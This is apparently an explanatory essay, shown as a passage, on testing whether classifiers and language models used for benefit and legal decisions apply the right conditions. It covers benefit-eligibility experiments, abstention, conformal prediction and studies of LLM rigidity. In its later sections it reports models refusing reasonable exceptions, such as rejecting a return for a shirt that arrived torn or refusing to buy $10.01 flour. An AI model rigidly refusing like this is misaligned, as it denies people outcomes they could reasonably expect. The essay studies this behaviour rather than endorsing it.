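On a test in which every ineligible claimant failed only one condition, the three networks scored 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. If half the claimants in the test were eligible, as in a later replication, a network that had learned four of the conditions perfectly would have scored 83%. All three scored lower, so they must have learned some of those four imperfectly too.

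### Better training cases

Bench-Capon next trained the networks on 1,200 eligible claimants and 1,200 who each failed exactly one condition. A 40-year-old woman in this set met every condition except age, so only her age could explain the refusal.

The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80% in this training. The other two scored 97.91% and 98.08% on the single-failure test. They now approved women from about 45 and men from about 50. Both ages are 15 years too low, but the five-year gap between them is correct. The two networks also handled distance roughly as they should, but they accepted the spouses of both in-patients and out-patients at 40 miles.

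The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% on the original test both before and after this change, even though the first version ignored age and the second had roughly learned it.

Bench-Capon also had to know the six conditions to make the repair, because he could not otherwise have built claimants who failed only one. Inspecting the network was a poor substitute for knowing them. The weights did not show that sex mattered more than some of the noise factors. When he trained a network in reverse, to produce typical factor values from a decision, two noise factors stood out more than sex did, and neither distance nor type of patient ranked in the top twelve.

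An expert can also help without stating the whole rule. Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, used the same benefit to test a program that accepts reasons for individual decisions, such as "she received credit because she is rich", and must then find rules that use those reasons. According to Steging, Renooij and colleagues (2023), in *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, the program found a very accurate set of rules after experts explained six cases it had got wrong, and the only flaw was a slightly inaccurate distance limit. The method suits law, where officials often record brief reasons, but it works only if somebody wrote the reasons down or can still supply them.

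### The replication

In their 2021 study, Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with training sets of 2,400 cases, as in the original, and with sets of 50,000. They ran everything 50 times and averaged the results. The three network designs performed similarly, and the table gives the percentages for the simplest. The age and distance tests each vary only the condition they are named for. A network that approved everyone would score 42.5% on the age test and 50% on the distance test.

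| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

Twenty times as much ordinary data improved results on the age and distance tests less than 2,400 well-chosen cases did. A network could reach the 99.8% score while ignoring these two conditions. In the replication's data, only about 30% of randomly generated claimants were under the capital limit, about 19% had paid enough contributions, half were spouses, and half were in the UK. Multiplying these shares gives only about 1.4% of random claimants who met all four conditions. A network that applied those four and ignored age and distance would therefore have scored about 99.8% on the ordinary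 test.

With 2,400 cases, the better training set lowered ordinary accuracy from 99.0% to 96.1%. An agency that compared the two networks on ordinary accuracy would therefore have chosen the one trained on the worse set, which could barely distinguish pensioners from children.

Steging and colleagues also tried a simplified benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no noise. The networks learned both conditions almost perfectly, so they could represent them. In the full version, the other four conditions explained nearly all the refusals, which left little error for training to correct.

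### A real statute

The same team then turned to a real law, the part of the Dutch civil code that says when someone must pay for damage they have caused. The act must be unlawful, for example because it violates a right or a statutory duty. It must also be imputable to the person, meaning that it was their fault or that the law or common opinion makes them answerable for it. Steging and colleagues expressed the law as five conditions on ten yes-or-no factors. This gives 1,024 possible cases, and the person has to pay in 112 of them. (The paper's formulas swap the labels for unlawfulness and imputability, but the sizes of its test sets match the statute.)

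Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which covered all the possibilities, were almost perfect. The researchers point out that an agency with every possible case could look up the answer. They therefore also trained networks on 500 cases that covered about 35% of the possibilities. These networks scored between 98% and 99% on a general test with equal numbers of each outcome.

The imputability test consists of the 128 cases that meet all the other conditions. The person must pay in 112 of them but not in the other 16, where nothing makes the person answerable. The three networks scored 91.2%, 94.4% and 91.5%, not far above the 87.5% that a network would get by always answering "must pay".

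Two of the paper's figures for the third network are inconsistent. Its average output in the 16 cases was reportedly 0.875, when it should have been 0, and the paper concludes that the network was wrong in 87.5% of them. That would be 14 errors and an accuracy of 89.1%. The reported accuracy of 91.45% instead implies about 11 errors, or two thirds of the 16, since the network got the other 112 cases right. Steging's seminar slides, *Responsible AI* (2022), give the 91.45% without the 0.875. They also report a correlation of 0.26 between the network's answers and the correct ones, which fits the higher error rate better. With either error rate, the network usually assigned liability for acts that the law does not impute to the person. The second network made fewer errors, about 7 at most.

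The general test could hardly detect this. Of the 912 possible cases in which the person does not have to pay, only 16 fail on imputability alone, so a network that did not use imputability would still have scored about 99.1%. The training set had the same weakness, because on average only about four of its 500 rows showed a person who was not liable for this reason alone.

### Testing the rationale

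Steging and colleagues turned these experiments into a general test with three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy, and continue if it is high enough.
2. Choose a condition that experts know to be relevant, and build a dedicated test set in which only that condition decides the outcome.
3. See how the classifier performs on that set.

They compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check one part of a program at a time. The method doesn't require access to the classifier's weights, so an agency could use it on a product whose maker keeps the formula secret.

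In a later paper, *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij add a fourth step, retraining on better-chosen cases. They used a model of the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, with 32 factors grouped into five issues, and generated 5,000 artificial cases from it. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, the first network scored 99.5 overall but 93.1 and 94.9 on the two most complicated issues. Training on cases that failed only one issue raised these scores to 98.3 and 99.1, and the overall score to 99.9. The method still helped when the researchers used much less data, blanked out some of the facts or reversed up to about 30% of them.

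Popular tools for explaining a classifier, such as SHAP and LIME, are less reliable for this purpose. These two estimate how much each factor contributes to an output. In *Rationale discovery and explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) applied both to networks of this kind. According to Steging's slides, 11 of the 12 real factors had a high impact in the benefit network with the faulty rationale. The exception was sex, which matters only between the ages of 60 and 65. An inspector would have concluded that the network used the right factors, although it used some of them wrongly.

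The dedicated tests cover only conditions that an expert already knows. If experts can state every condition, a program that applies those conditions directly would beat the network, according to the fair-trial study. The tests are therefore most useful where experts know only some of the conditions. In bail decisions, for instance, an expert could check that a violent charge raises the predicted risk of violence without knowing everything else that should affect that risk.

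Tests of this kind cannot reveal an unrecorded feature such as the closed road, because two claimants who differ only in that feature have identical inputs.

### Language models

Language models read a description in words instead of a row of numbers, but they too can ignore a relevant fact they are given. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) tested seven models on puzzles about witnesses. The rule was to believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying.

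In one puzzle, Alice says that a train is late. Bob and Charlie both say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. Dan's statement discredits Charlie's but not Bob's, so the correct answer is not to believe Alice. The answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned Bob but used only Charlie's and Dan's statements to conclude that the train was late. The model solved the puzzle correctly when the researchers put Dan's statement first and Alice's last.

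On simple chains of up to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o was right 72% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model built for step-by-step reasoning, solved all 75 chains it received. It also solved 92% of 262 branching puzzles that at least one of the other two got wrong. These models are now old, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that newer ones got all 43 of its straightforward eligibility scenarios right, though they had trouble with chains of exceptions.

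Other recent work examines the reasons models give. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) checks 86,784 responses to tasks such as applying a policy or contract, condition by condition. The stated grounds for correct decisions often had omissions or inconsistencies. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) asks law students to assess GPT 5.4's reasoning about human rights cases separately from its predictions.

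A model's stated reasons are weaker evidence of which conditions it uses than a test that changes one fact and checks whether the answer changes. The stated reasons may omit a condition the model used or include one it did not use, as GPT-4o's did with Bob. The test works for language models as well as for networks.

### From invented cases to real ones

One counterexample, even an artificial one, is enough to show that high accuracy does not guarantee a sound rationale. How often real classifiers have this fault depends heavily on how many refused claimants fail only one condition.

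Bench-Capon thought that real claims might resemble his second training set, because people tend to apply only if they have some chance, and those who fail would mostly fail narrowly, on one or two conditions. But he warned that this assumes claimants understand the conditions. The files will also contain few clear refusals on age if almost nobody under 55 applies for a pensioners' benefit, and a network could then ignore a claimant's youth without losing accuracy until a 40-year-old applies. An agency can check for this by counting the past claims that failed on age alone. If there were only a handful, the overall score is almost no evidence of whether the classifier has learned the age condition.

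The experiments provide no evidence about unrecorded features, because the programs worked out every right answer from the recorded factors, so the list was complete by design. The list may be incomplete in real files, and accuracy is a poor guide to that too. The classifier's answer counts as a success if it matches the decision of an official who never heard about the flood, but if the official did hear about it, the answer counts as one more error, and the twelve values don't show why. A high score therefore shows neither that the classifier has learned the listed factors nor that the list is complete.

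The right answer is also harder to determine in real cases. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) used fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Seven-judge Chambers had decided 5,902 of them, and the 17-judge Grand Chamber, which has the final word, had decided 191. Nobody knows how the Grand Chamber would have ruled on the rest. Models trained on the Chamber decisions as they stood had a correlation of 0.14 with later Chamber decisions and about −0.05 with later Grand Chamber decisions. Models trained only on Grand Chamber cases had correlations of about 0 and 0.19, respectively. The results show that the choice of which past decisions to treat as correct can change what a model learns. They do not show which method is best, because the test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases and the results varied widely between runs.

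An agency can partly avoid this difficulty by using invented claimants to test a classifier trained on real claims. It could copy a successful claim, change the claimant's age to 40 and see whether the output changes. The benefit's conditions already determine the correct output, so nobody would have to guess how a higher court might rule.

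## Whether software can tell that a case is unfamiliar

An agency can test a classifier on invented claimants before using it, but only for conditions that somebody thinks to test. With abstention, a safeguard applied to each claim as it arrives, the software answers the claims it is likely to get right and passes the rest to an official. This helps only if the claims it passes on include the ones it would have got wrong.

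### Answering only some claims

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces the idea to a rule that Chow published in 1957 for machines that read characters. The machine should refuse to answer when no reading is probable enough. Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, describe the modern version as a pair of functions. The classifier f gives an answer, and a second function g decides whether to use it:

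g(x) = 1 if confidence(x) > γ, otherwise 0

The system outputs f(x) when g(x) is 1 and sends the case to a person when g(x) is 0. Researchers judge the pair (f, g) by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases.

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 claims for the hospital benefit:

| Confidence | Claims | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 600 | 6 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 250 | 25 |
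| Below 0.80 | 150 | 45 |

If the agency uses every answer, coverage is 100% and the error rate is 7.6%. With the threshold γ at 0.80, the software answers 850 claims and gets 31 wrong, so coverage falls to 85% and the error rate to 3.6%. At 0.95 it answers 600 claims, with an error rate of 1%. Officials have to read about three more claims for each error removed by raising the threshold to 0.80, and ten more for each error removed by raising it from 0.80 to 0.95.

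Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, gives a rule for choosing the threshold. The software should answer when its chance of error is no higher than the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong decision. If a review costs £20 and a wrong decision does £400 of harm, the limit is 5% and the threshold is 0.95. The rule works only if the confidence figures are accurate, so that the software is right about 95% of the claims it scores at 0.95, and if officials decide the referred claims correctly.

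Software may refer cases from some groups more often than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is concentrated in groups with few past cases, and that abstaining can widen the accuracy gap between groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises the same concern about small subgroups. It proposes abstaining only when the past cases rule out both possible answers, instead of whenever confidence is low.

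### Low confidence

The simplest signal is the classifier's own output. An output of 0.55, about midway between "refuse" and "pay", is a reason to ask an official. Checking for such outputs catches claims close to a limit that the network has roughly learned, such as the limit on capital, but it can easily miss a factor the network hasn't learned. For example, Bench-Capon's networks that ignored age would probably have approved a child's claim even under a strict confidence threshold.

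Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that confidence measures how clearly a classifier prefers one known class to another, not how much the case resembles the training cases. A program that has learned only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other. They tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence measures also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. In a similar test on text, more than 90% of the examples from two unfamiliar collections were accepted.

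Santosh and colleagues tried 80 combinations of model, training method and confidence measure on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The best measures came from running a model many times with random parts of it switched off and combining the results. The largest model was more accurate than its smaller version, but it was overconfident on the harder tasks.

Builders can also train a system to abstain instead of adding a threshold afterwards. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that the apparent advantage of this training in language models comes largely from better answers, not from better choices about when to abstain. A lower error rate after such training is therefore weak evidence that a system has become better at detecting its own mistakes.

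### Distance from past cases

Novelty detection compares the new case with the training cases. One common method measures the average distance from a claim to the ten most similar past claims, after scaling the factors so that pounds and miles are comparable. Other methods estimate how densely past claims cluster around the new one.

These methods can detect an unfamiliar combination of features. No past claim closely matches the claim of the woman who lives near the hospital but goes abroad for the winter, so a distance measure might flag it even if the network recommends payment with high confidence. It might also flag a man of 40 if nobody under 55 had ever applied. In Bench-Capon's invented data, however, 40-year-olds were common, so the man would have looked familiar, and the measure would not have revealed that the network had failed to learn the age condition.

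A distance measure also counts differences that do not matter. In tests by Li and colleagues, restricting one such measure to the most useful features raised its score by more than ten points on average. But the most useful features varied with the kind of unfamiliar image, which nobody knows in advance.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, tested 17 detection methods on 14 tables of data, which resemble an agency's files more than images do. The methods had to flag rows from a class missing from the training examples but accept ordinary rows from new sources, such as people or time periods not in those examples. The score is the chance that a method rates a row from a missing class as stranger than an ordinary row, so guessing gives 50%.

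Confidence averaged 56.6%, a standard distance measure 74.2%, and the researchers' combination of confidence and distances 81.8%, though the combination scored 48.8% on its worst table. On one table of gesture data, the median confidence was 0.98 for ordinary rows from familiar sources, 0.76 for the missing class, and 0.51 for ordinary rows from new sources. A confidence threshold there would have referred many ordinary rows from new sources before rows from the missing class.

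Wu and colleagues also found that the usual way of testing detectors is too easy, because the training and test rows come from the same sources. On six of the tables, eight methods scored 5.2 to 15.8 points lower when the ordinary test rows came from new sources. A benefits agency that tests a detector on claims from its existing offices could therefore get far more false alarms than it expects on claims from a new office.

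These results apply only indirectly to benefits decisions, where the answer is always "pay" or "refuse" and no new class can appear. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied abstention on cases that differ from the training data, and that those who have mostly looked at new classes. Chen and Akoglu (2026), in *MacrOData*, offer more than 2,400 tabular datasets for finding unusual rows, but few published tests of abstention use legal decisions, and even fewer use welfare claims.

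### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a measure of strangeness into a set of plausible answers, with a limit on how often the set leaves out the right one. The agency sets aside n past claims and gives each a score A, which is higher the worse the claim fits its decision. It then tries each possible answer y on the new claim. *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

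p(y) = (1 + number of past claims with Aᵢ ≥ A(x, y)) / (n + 1)

The software keeps every answer for which p(y) is greater than α, the error rate the agency will tolerate. Suppose α is 0.05 and there are 99 past claims. If 39 of them fit their decisions no better than the new claim fits "pay", then p(pay) is 40/100, or 0.40. If only one fits its decision no better than the new claim fits "refuse", then p(refuse) is 2/100, or 0.02. The software therefore keeps "pay" and drops "refuse".

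| New claim | p(pay) | p(refuse) | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.02 | Pay |
| Borderline | 0.12 | 0.09 | Both |
| Unlike past claims | 0.01 | 0.03 | Neither |

The software answers the first claim and refers the other two. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an empty set means a case is too unusual to fit any of the classes. An official would want to know whether a claim was borderline or unusual, but *Cherry-pick Override* points out that abstention systems often have only one kind of refusal.

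What the method detects depends on the choice of A. If A measures the distance to past claims with the same decision, an unfamiliar combination of features can produce an empty set. If A is based only on the classifier's confidence, the method will usually return a single answer when the classifier is confident but wrong.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer for at least a share 1 − α of new claims. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that this is an average. Paying all 100 claims that look identical on paper is right for 96 of them, which satisfies a 95% guarantee, but it is wrong for all four claimants affected by the flood.

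Saka, of the company JudicialMind, applied conformal prediction and related error controls to 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The system had to predict whether the court had found any violation, which it had in about 90% of the cases. With a target of 95% accuracy, the tuned system answered 14% of the cases, got 96.8% of those right, and left the other 86% for people to read. For the rarer answer, "no violation", the error rate exceeded its limit in 46% of the trial runs, which Saka attributes to the small number of such cases.

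### When new cases stop resembling old ones

The conformal guarantee also assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) shows how badly the method can fail when they are not. The prediction sets from five models of kidney disease were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and four of the models met that target on test patients from the original dataset. On patients from a different dataset, the sets contained the right answer only 21% to 25% of the time. An agency could discover such a failure only by checking the software's answers against correct decisions.

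Saka's trial split the cases at random, so it did not test this assumption. Courts receive cases over time, and the law changes during that time. Fairly simple models from 2019 identified violations of nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights with an average accuracy of 75%. When they predicted later cases from earlier ones, their average accuracy was between 58% and 68%.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning*, ran a more controlled comparison on fair-trial cases. For each test year, they trained models either on earlier cases alone or on the same number of cases from both before and after that year. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, BERT, an early language model, averaged 21.8 with the mixed cases and 8.2 with earlier cases alone from 1979 to 2022. From 2000 onward, the two averages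 were nearly equal, at 26.7 and 26.3. One of the other three methods did better with earlier cases alone. The researchers suggest that fair-trial law stayed stable enough for old cases to remain useful.

Ukrainian law changed much more. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained text models to predict whether a court had granted a civil or commercial claim in full, in part or not at all. A large model trained on decisions from 2008 to 2013 scored 68.2 out of 100 on that period, but 41.0 on decisions from 2022 to 2026, after Russia's full-scale invasion. Part of the drop came from the newer cases being harder, as even a model trained on the newer period scored only 59.1 on it. The other 18 points or so came from relying on old cases.

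In a smaller model, predictions of dismissals worsened most. Ovcharov's explanation is that martial law created grounds for dismissal that the older files do not contain. Training the general-purpose models further on each later period in turn raised their scores on the newest cases by 16.5 to 19 points.

A detector may flag new legal terms or unusual values, but some changes don't appear in the case description. When Parliament raises the capital limit, for example, the claims look the same as before, but the correct answers change. Somebody has to tell the agency's programmers about the new limit, or compare the software's answers with decisions made since the change.

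### Learning to defer

The methods described so far estimate whether the classifier is likely to be wrong. In learning to defer, the system uses past results to estimate both the classifier's and a person's error rates for each case description, and passes the case to the person when the person's rate is lower.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) includes the unrecorded feature in its model. An algorithm has the recorded data, X, while a manager has private information, U, perhaps from an interview. The algorithm can recommend hiring, recommend against it, or make no recommendation. In an online experiment with 25 made-up applicants per person, the best design was based on the assumption that people would follow a recommendation only when they were unsure. People using it made better decisions than people without help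 or any of the algorithms alone.

Deferral can sometimes catch an unrecorded feature indirectly. Suppose the form records the claimant's district, and officials who asked about the journey had decided earlier claims from the flooded valley correctly while the classifier had not. The system could then learn to refer claims from that district to officials, who would read the valley's five claims and could correct all four errors. But the system needs a record of officials doing better than the classifier, and no such record exists at the time of the first flood.

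### Claims that look ordinary

Without a clue such as the district, none of these methods can pick out the four flooded claims. Like f, the function g takes only x as input, so it must treat all 100 claims alike. With a confidence score of 0.96 and a threshold of 0.95, the software answers every one and gets four wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.97 sends all 100 to officials, who then have to find the four.

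Abstention works better when the missing feature is common. If closed roads affected 40 of the 100 claims, and past decisions had taken them into account, a well-trained classifier's confidence in "pay" would fall to about 0.60. The software would then refer the whole group, even though it had no information about roads. A rare but decisive fact, such as Meehl's broken leg, barely lowers the confidence score.

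A free-text box changes this by adding to x. Suppose the form asks, "Is there anything about your visits that we haven't asked?" and an official reads every claim that includes an answer. If 30 of the 100 claimants write something, including three of the four affected by the flood, officials read 30 claims instead of 100 and can correct three of the four errors. The fourth claimant wrote nothing, so her claim still looks ordinary.

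A narrower question, such as "Is your usual route closed?", would probably prompt more of the claimants affected by the flood to mention the road, but someone has to foresee the problem to ask about it. The open question can reveal problems nobody foresaw, but only if claimants realize what matters and don't stand to lose by saying it.

If the agency used novelty detection to save time on the comments, the software could flag one that is unusual but irrelevant, such as a mention of a husband's career as a trapeze artist, and miss "I come by ferry now", which is plain English but could decide the claim. To sort the comments properly, software would have to work out whether what the claimant wrote changes the right answer.

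## Whether language models that read the whole case make exceptions

A language model could read claimants' free-text answers, their letters and the notes of their phone calls. Because the model takes ordinary sentences as input, nobody would have to list road closures as a factor in advance. An unforeseen fact in the file can therefore affect the output, but the model may still give it no weight.

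### What reading the file changes

A language model is still a function of its input, apart from some randomness in its answers, but its input is the text of the whole file, t, instead of the twelve values in x. If two claimants have the same twelve values but only one of the files mentions a ferry, f(t) can differ between them.

This lowers the minimum number of errors. In the free-text example, 30 of the 100 claimants write a comment, including three of the four affected by the flood. A model that understood the comments could refuse those three and pay the other 97, which would leave one error instead of four.

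The model may not reach that minimum. If it reads the three comments about the flood and pays anyway, it makes the same four errors as the classifier. If it gives comments too much weight, it might refuse some of the 27 claimants who wrote about something else.

### The torn shirt

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) uses ten short scenarios to test how much weight models give to unusual facts. Each scenario has a policy and a request that breaks it. In one, a company accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Each scenario has six versions. In other versions of this one, the shirt arrives fraying, rumpled or ripped in half.

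The researchers recruited 303 people in the United States, who each answered one randomly chosen version of every scenario, so about 50 people saw each version. The researchers also asked 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta the same questions. All the models were released in 2024 or 2025.

In the torn-shirt case, 72.7% of people accepted the return, often because the damage was not the customer's fault. The models refused it in the vast majority of their answers. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, answered that the shirt did not meet the policy because it was not in its original condition, even though the prompt included the fact that the shirt had arrived torn.

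People were significantly more willing than the models to make exceptions in nearly all 60 versions:

| Developer | Versions in which people refused significantly less often than the models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 60 of 60 |
| Anthropic | 58 of 60 |
| Meta | 55 of 60 |
| Google | 48 of 60 |

The researchers also calculated how far each model's refusal rate was from people's, on average:

gap = average of |model's refusal rate − people's refusal rate| over all versions

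Since 27.3% of people refused to take back the torn shirt, a model that always refuses differs from them by 72.7 percentage points on that version. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an average gap of 42.6 points.

A small gap means a model agrees with these 303 people, who may themselves be wrong. In another scenario, families with a monthly income of up to $150 get food stamps the same day, and others may wait up to 45 days. When a family had $151, 79.1% of people handed them over immediately, which a real welfare counselor might have no power to do. People also refused the return most often when the shirt had arrived ripped in half, although that customer seems to have the strongest complaint. With about 50 answers per version, this result could be due to chance.

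### One cent over the limit

Some of the scenarios involve no unforeseen facts. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake says not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01, and 92.3% of people bought it. In another, a pizza chain delivers only within 10 miles. Most people (59.6%) accepted an order from 10.01 miles away, while 90.6% refused one from 25 miles away.

These policies already use price and distance. A classifier that used only price could match people's answers about the flour if its builders raised the threshold slightly. A model that won't spend the extra cent is rigid, but its refusal is no evidence of how it would treat a fact that the policy doesn't mention. The equivalent case under the hospital benefit is an in-patient's wife who lives 50.1 miles away.

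The torn shirt is more like the closed road, because the return policy covers the condition of the shirt but not who damaged it. The same is true of an airline passenger with an unchangeable ticket whose father is entering a hospice, and of a driver at a red light who sees someone faint on the sidewalk ahead. In the red-light case, 83.3% of people would drive through to help. Other scenarios combine a near miss with an unlisted fact. For example, a university applicant scores ten points below the entrance exam cutoff but has a doctor's note confirming serious illness on the day.

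The average gaps combine all these scenarios. But DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues report that the models were most flexible in the shirt and red-light scenarios, which both depend on a fact outside the policy. This suggests that such facts had some effect on the models' decisions, though seldom enough to make them accept the torn shirt.

The prompts were easier than real files in that they were only a few sentences long, so the model did not have to find the important fact among dozens of pages. But the shirt scenario was harder than the pensioner's claim because the model could accept the return only by departing from the policy. The prompt stated that the customer did not have the shirt in its original condition, which ruled out the argument that a shirt torn on arrival is still in that condition. In the pensioner's case, an official can take account of the road without departing from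 the conditions, by interpreting "distance" as distance travelled.

### Changing the prompt or the training

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tried three ways to make the models' decisions more like people's. They first told GPT-4o and three other models to apply one of three ethical theories, which judge actions by their consequences, by duties or by the character they show. The models still usually followed the policy. GPT-4o refused to buy the $10.01 flour under all three theories. When told to judge by consequences, it mentioned that the friend might be upset about the extra cent, but not that there would be no flour for the cake.

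Step-by-step reasoning helped slightly. When GPT-4o-mini had to analyze the policy and the exception before answering, its average gap fell from 45.3 to 40.6 points. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason in steps without being told to, also rarely made exceptions.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples, worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on people's answers to a single scenario. They trained some copies on only the "yes" or "no" answers and others on people's explanations as well, for example that the business was liable for shipping damage. The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

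| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations, which the paper's abstract calls critical, were critical only for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with plain answers. The GPT-4o figures are not fully comparable, because OpenAI's system rejected many of the training files. The result for plain answers covers four scenarios, the result for explanations covers five, and the result for the untrained model covers all ten.

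The last row matters most for unforeseen facts, because nobody can train a model on an exception that has not come up yet. For example, a model trained only on the flour scenario had to decide about shirts and plane tickets. To check that the models had not simply learned to say yes more often, the researchers compared the models' refusal rates with people's rates for the matching versions, and then with those human rates rearranged into every other possible order. The true order fitted far better than chance would explain.

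All the scenarios had the same short format, so the result may not carry over to long case files. An agency would also need better training examples than answers from people recruited online. A model trained on the food-stamp answers might learn to ignore income limits that officials cannot legally waive.

### A sympathetic war criminal

Judges are a more demanding comparison, because they know when the law permits an exception. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rate at which they upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants.

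*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares the experiment's 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students produced the opposite result, with decisions strongly associated with the precedent but not with sympathy for the defendant.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o. Like the students, it followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. The researchers tried several prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, reports that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

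GPT-4o was right to ignore these characteristics, because Spamann and Klöhn had deliberately chosen ones that were legally irrelevant to see whether they would influence judges anyway. The closed road, by contrast, is legally relevant once "distance" means distance travelled. The war crimes experiment did not test whether GPT-4o would use a relevant fact like that.

Posner and Saran nevertheless consider the judges' behavior a strength. Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, quotes their argument that judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral, social or policy results. GPT-4o decided like a student, and Posner and Saran infer from this that it did worse than the judges, since professionals are presumably better at judging than students.

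The inference is weak, because judges can be better than students overall and still be more easily influenced by a likeable defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. A judge who openly makes an exception for a closed road gives a reason that an appeal court can examine. An influence that never appears in the reasons looks more like bias, which is what *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* calls it.

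In the fine-tuning study, training on 50 people's answers to one scenario made GPT-4o much more flexible without changing its architecture. This casts doubt on the suggestion in Posner and Saran's summary that the model's strictness is deeply embedded in its architecture.

### Kansas or Nebraska

The judges' sensitivity to sympathy did not reappear in a larger experiment with a different case. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a dispute about a car accident. The researchers varied where the accident happened, which party was more sympathetic, and whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, one of which chooses the applicable law by a firm rule and the other by a looser standard. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges' decisions, and at best weak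 evidence that the law did.

Posner discussed a repeat of this experiment with AI models in an April 2026 lecture. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the models applied the law consistently and without mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent results and made some factual and legal errors. OpenAI's GPT-5 (released August 2025) gave the legally correct answer 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro (released November 2025) also made no errors.

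"Legally correct" here means following the law on a straightforward reading. A looser standard leaves judges some discretion, so some answers scored as wrong may have been legitimate uses of it. But a score of 52% on a choice between two states is hard to explain by discretion alone. An agency could reasonably take the result as evidence that newer models can apply settled law to ordinary cases. The result is not evidence of how they handle unforeseen facts, because the researchers again made sympathy legally irrelevant and included no unusual fact that should have changed the answer.

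In the lecture, Posner suggested that the models' consistency might be a weakness, since law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" For hospital benefit claims, the agency would want a strict reader when the issue is the capital limit, which officials cannot waive, and a more thoughtful one when the issue is the meaning of "distance".

### Law or justice

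Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested exceptions more closely by using cases in which following the rule seems unjust. Their six experiments compared GPT-4o and two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with ordinary people and legal professionals, and produced about 50,000 decisions.

People balanced the rule against the circumstances, but the models did not. When instructed to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when instructed to decide by justice, they disregarded the law. Requiring them to give reasons or supplying precedents changed little. They became somewhat less strict when prompted to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would decide, but they remained far more rigid than people.

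These results suggest that a model's strictness depends heavily on how an agency words its instructions. A model told to apply the six conditions might treat a letter about the flood as irrelevant, while the same model told to reach a fair result might pay claimants who plainly fail a condition. The agency needs a level of strictness between these two, which was difficult for these models.

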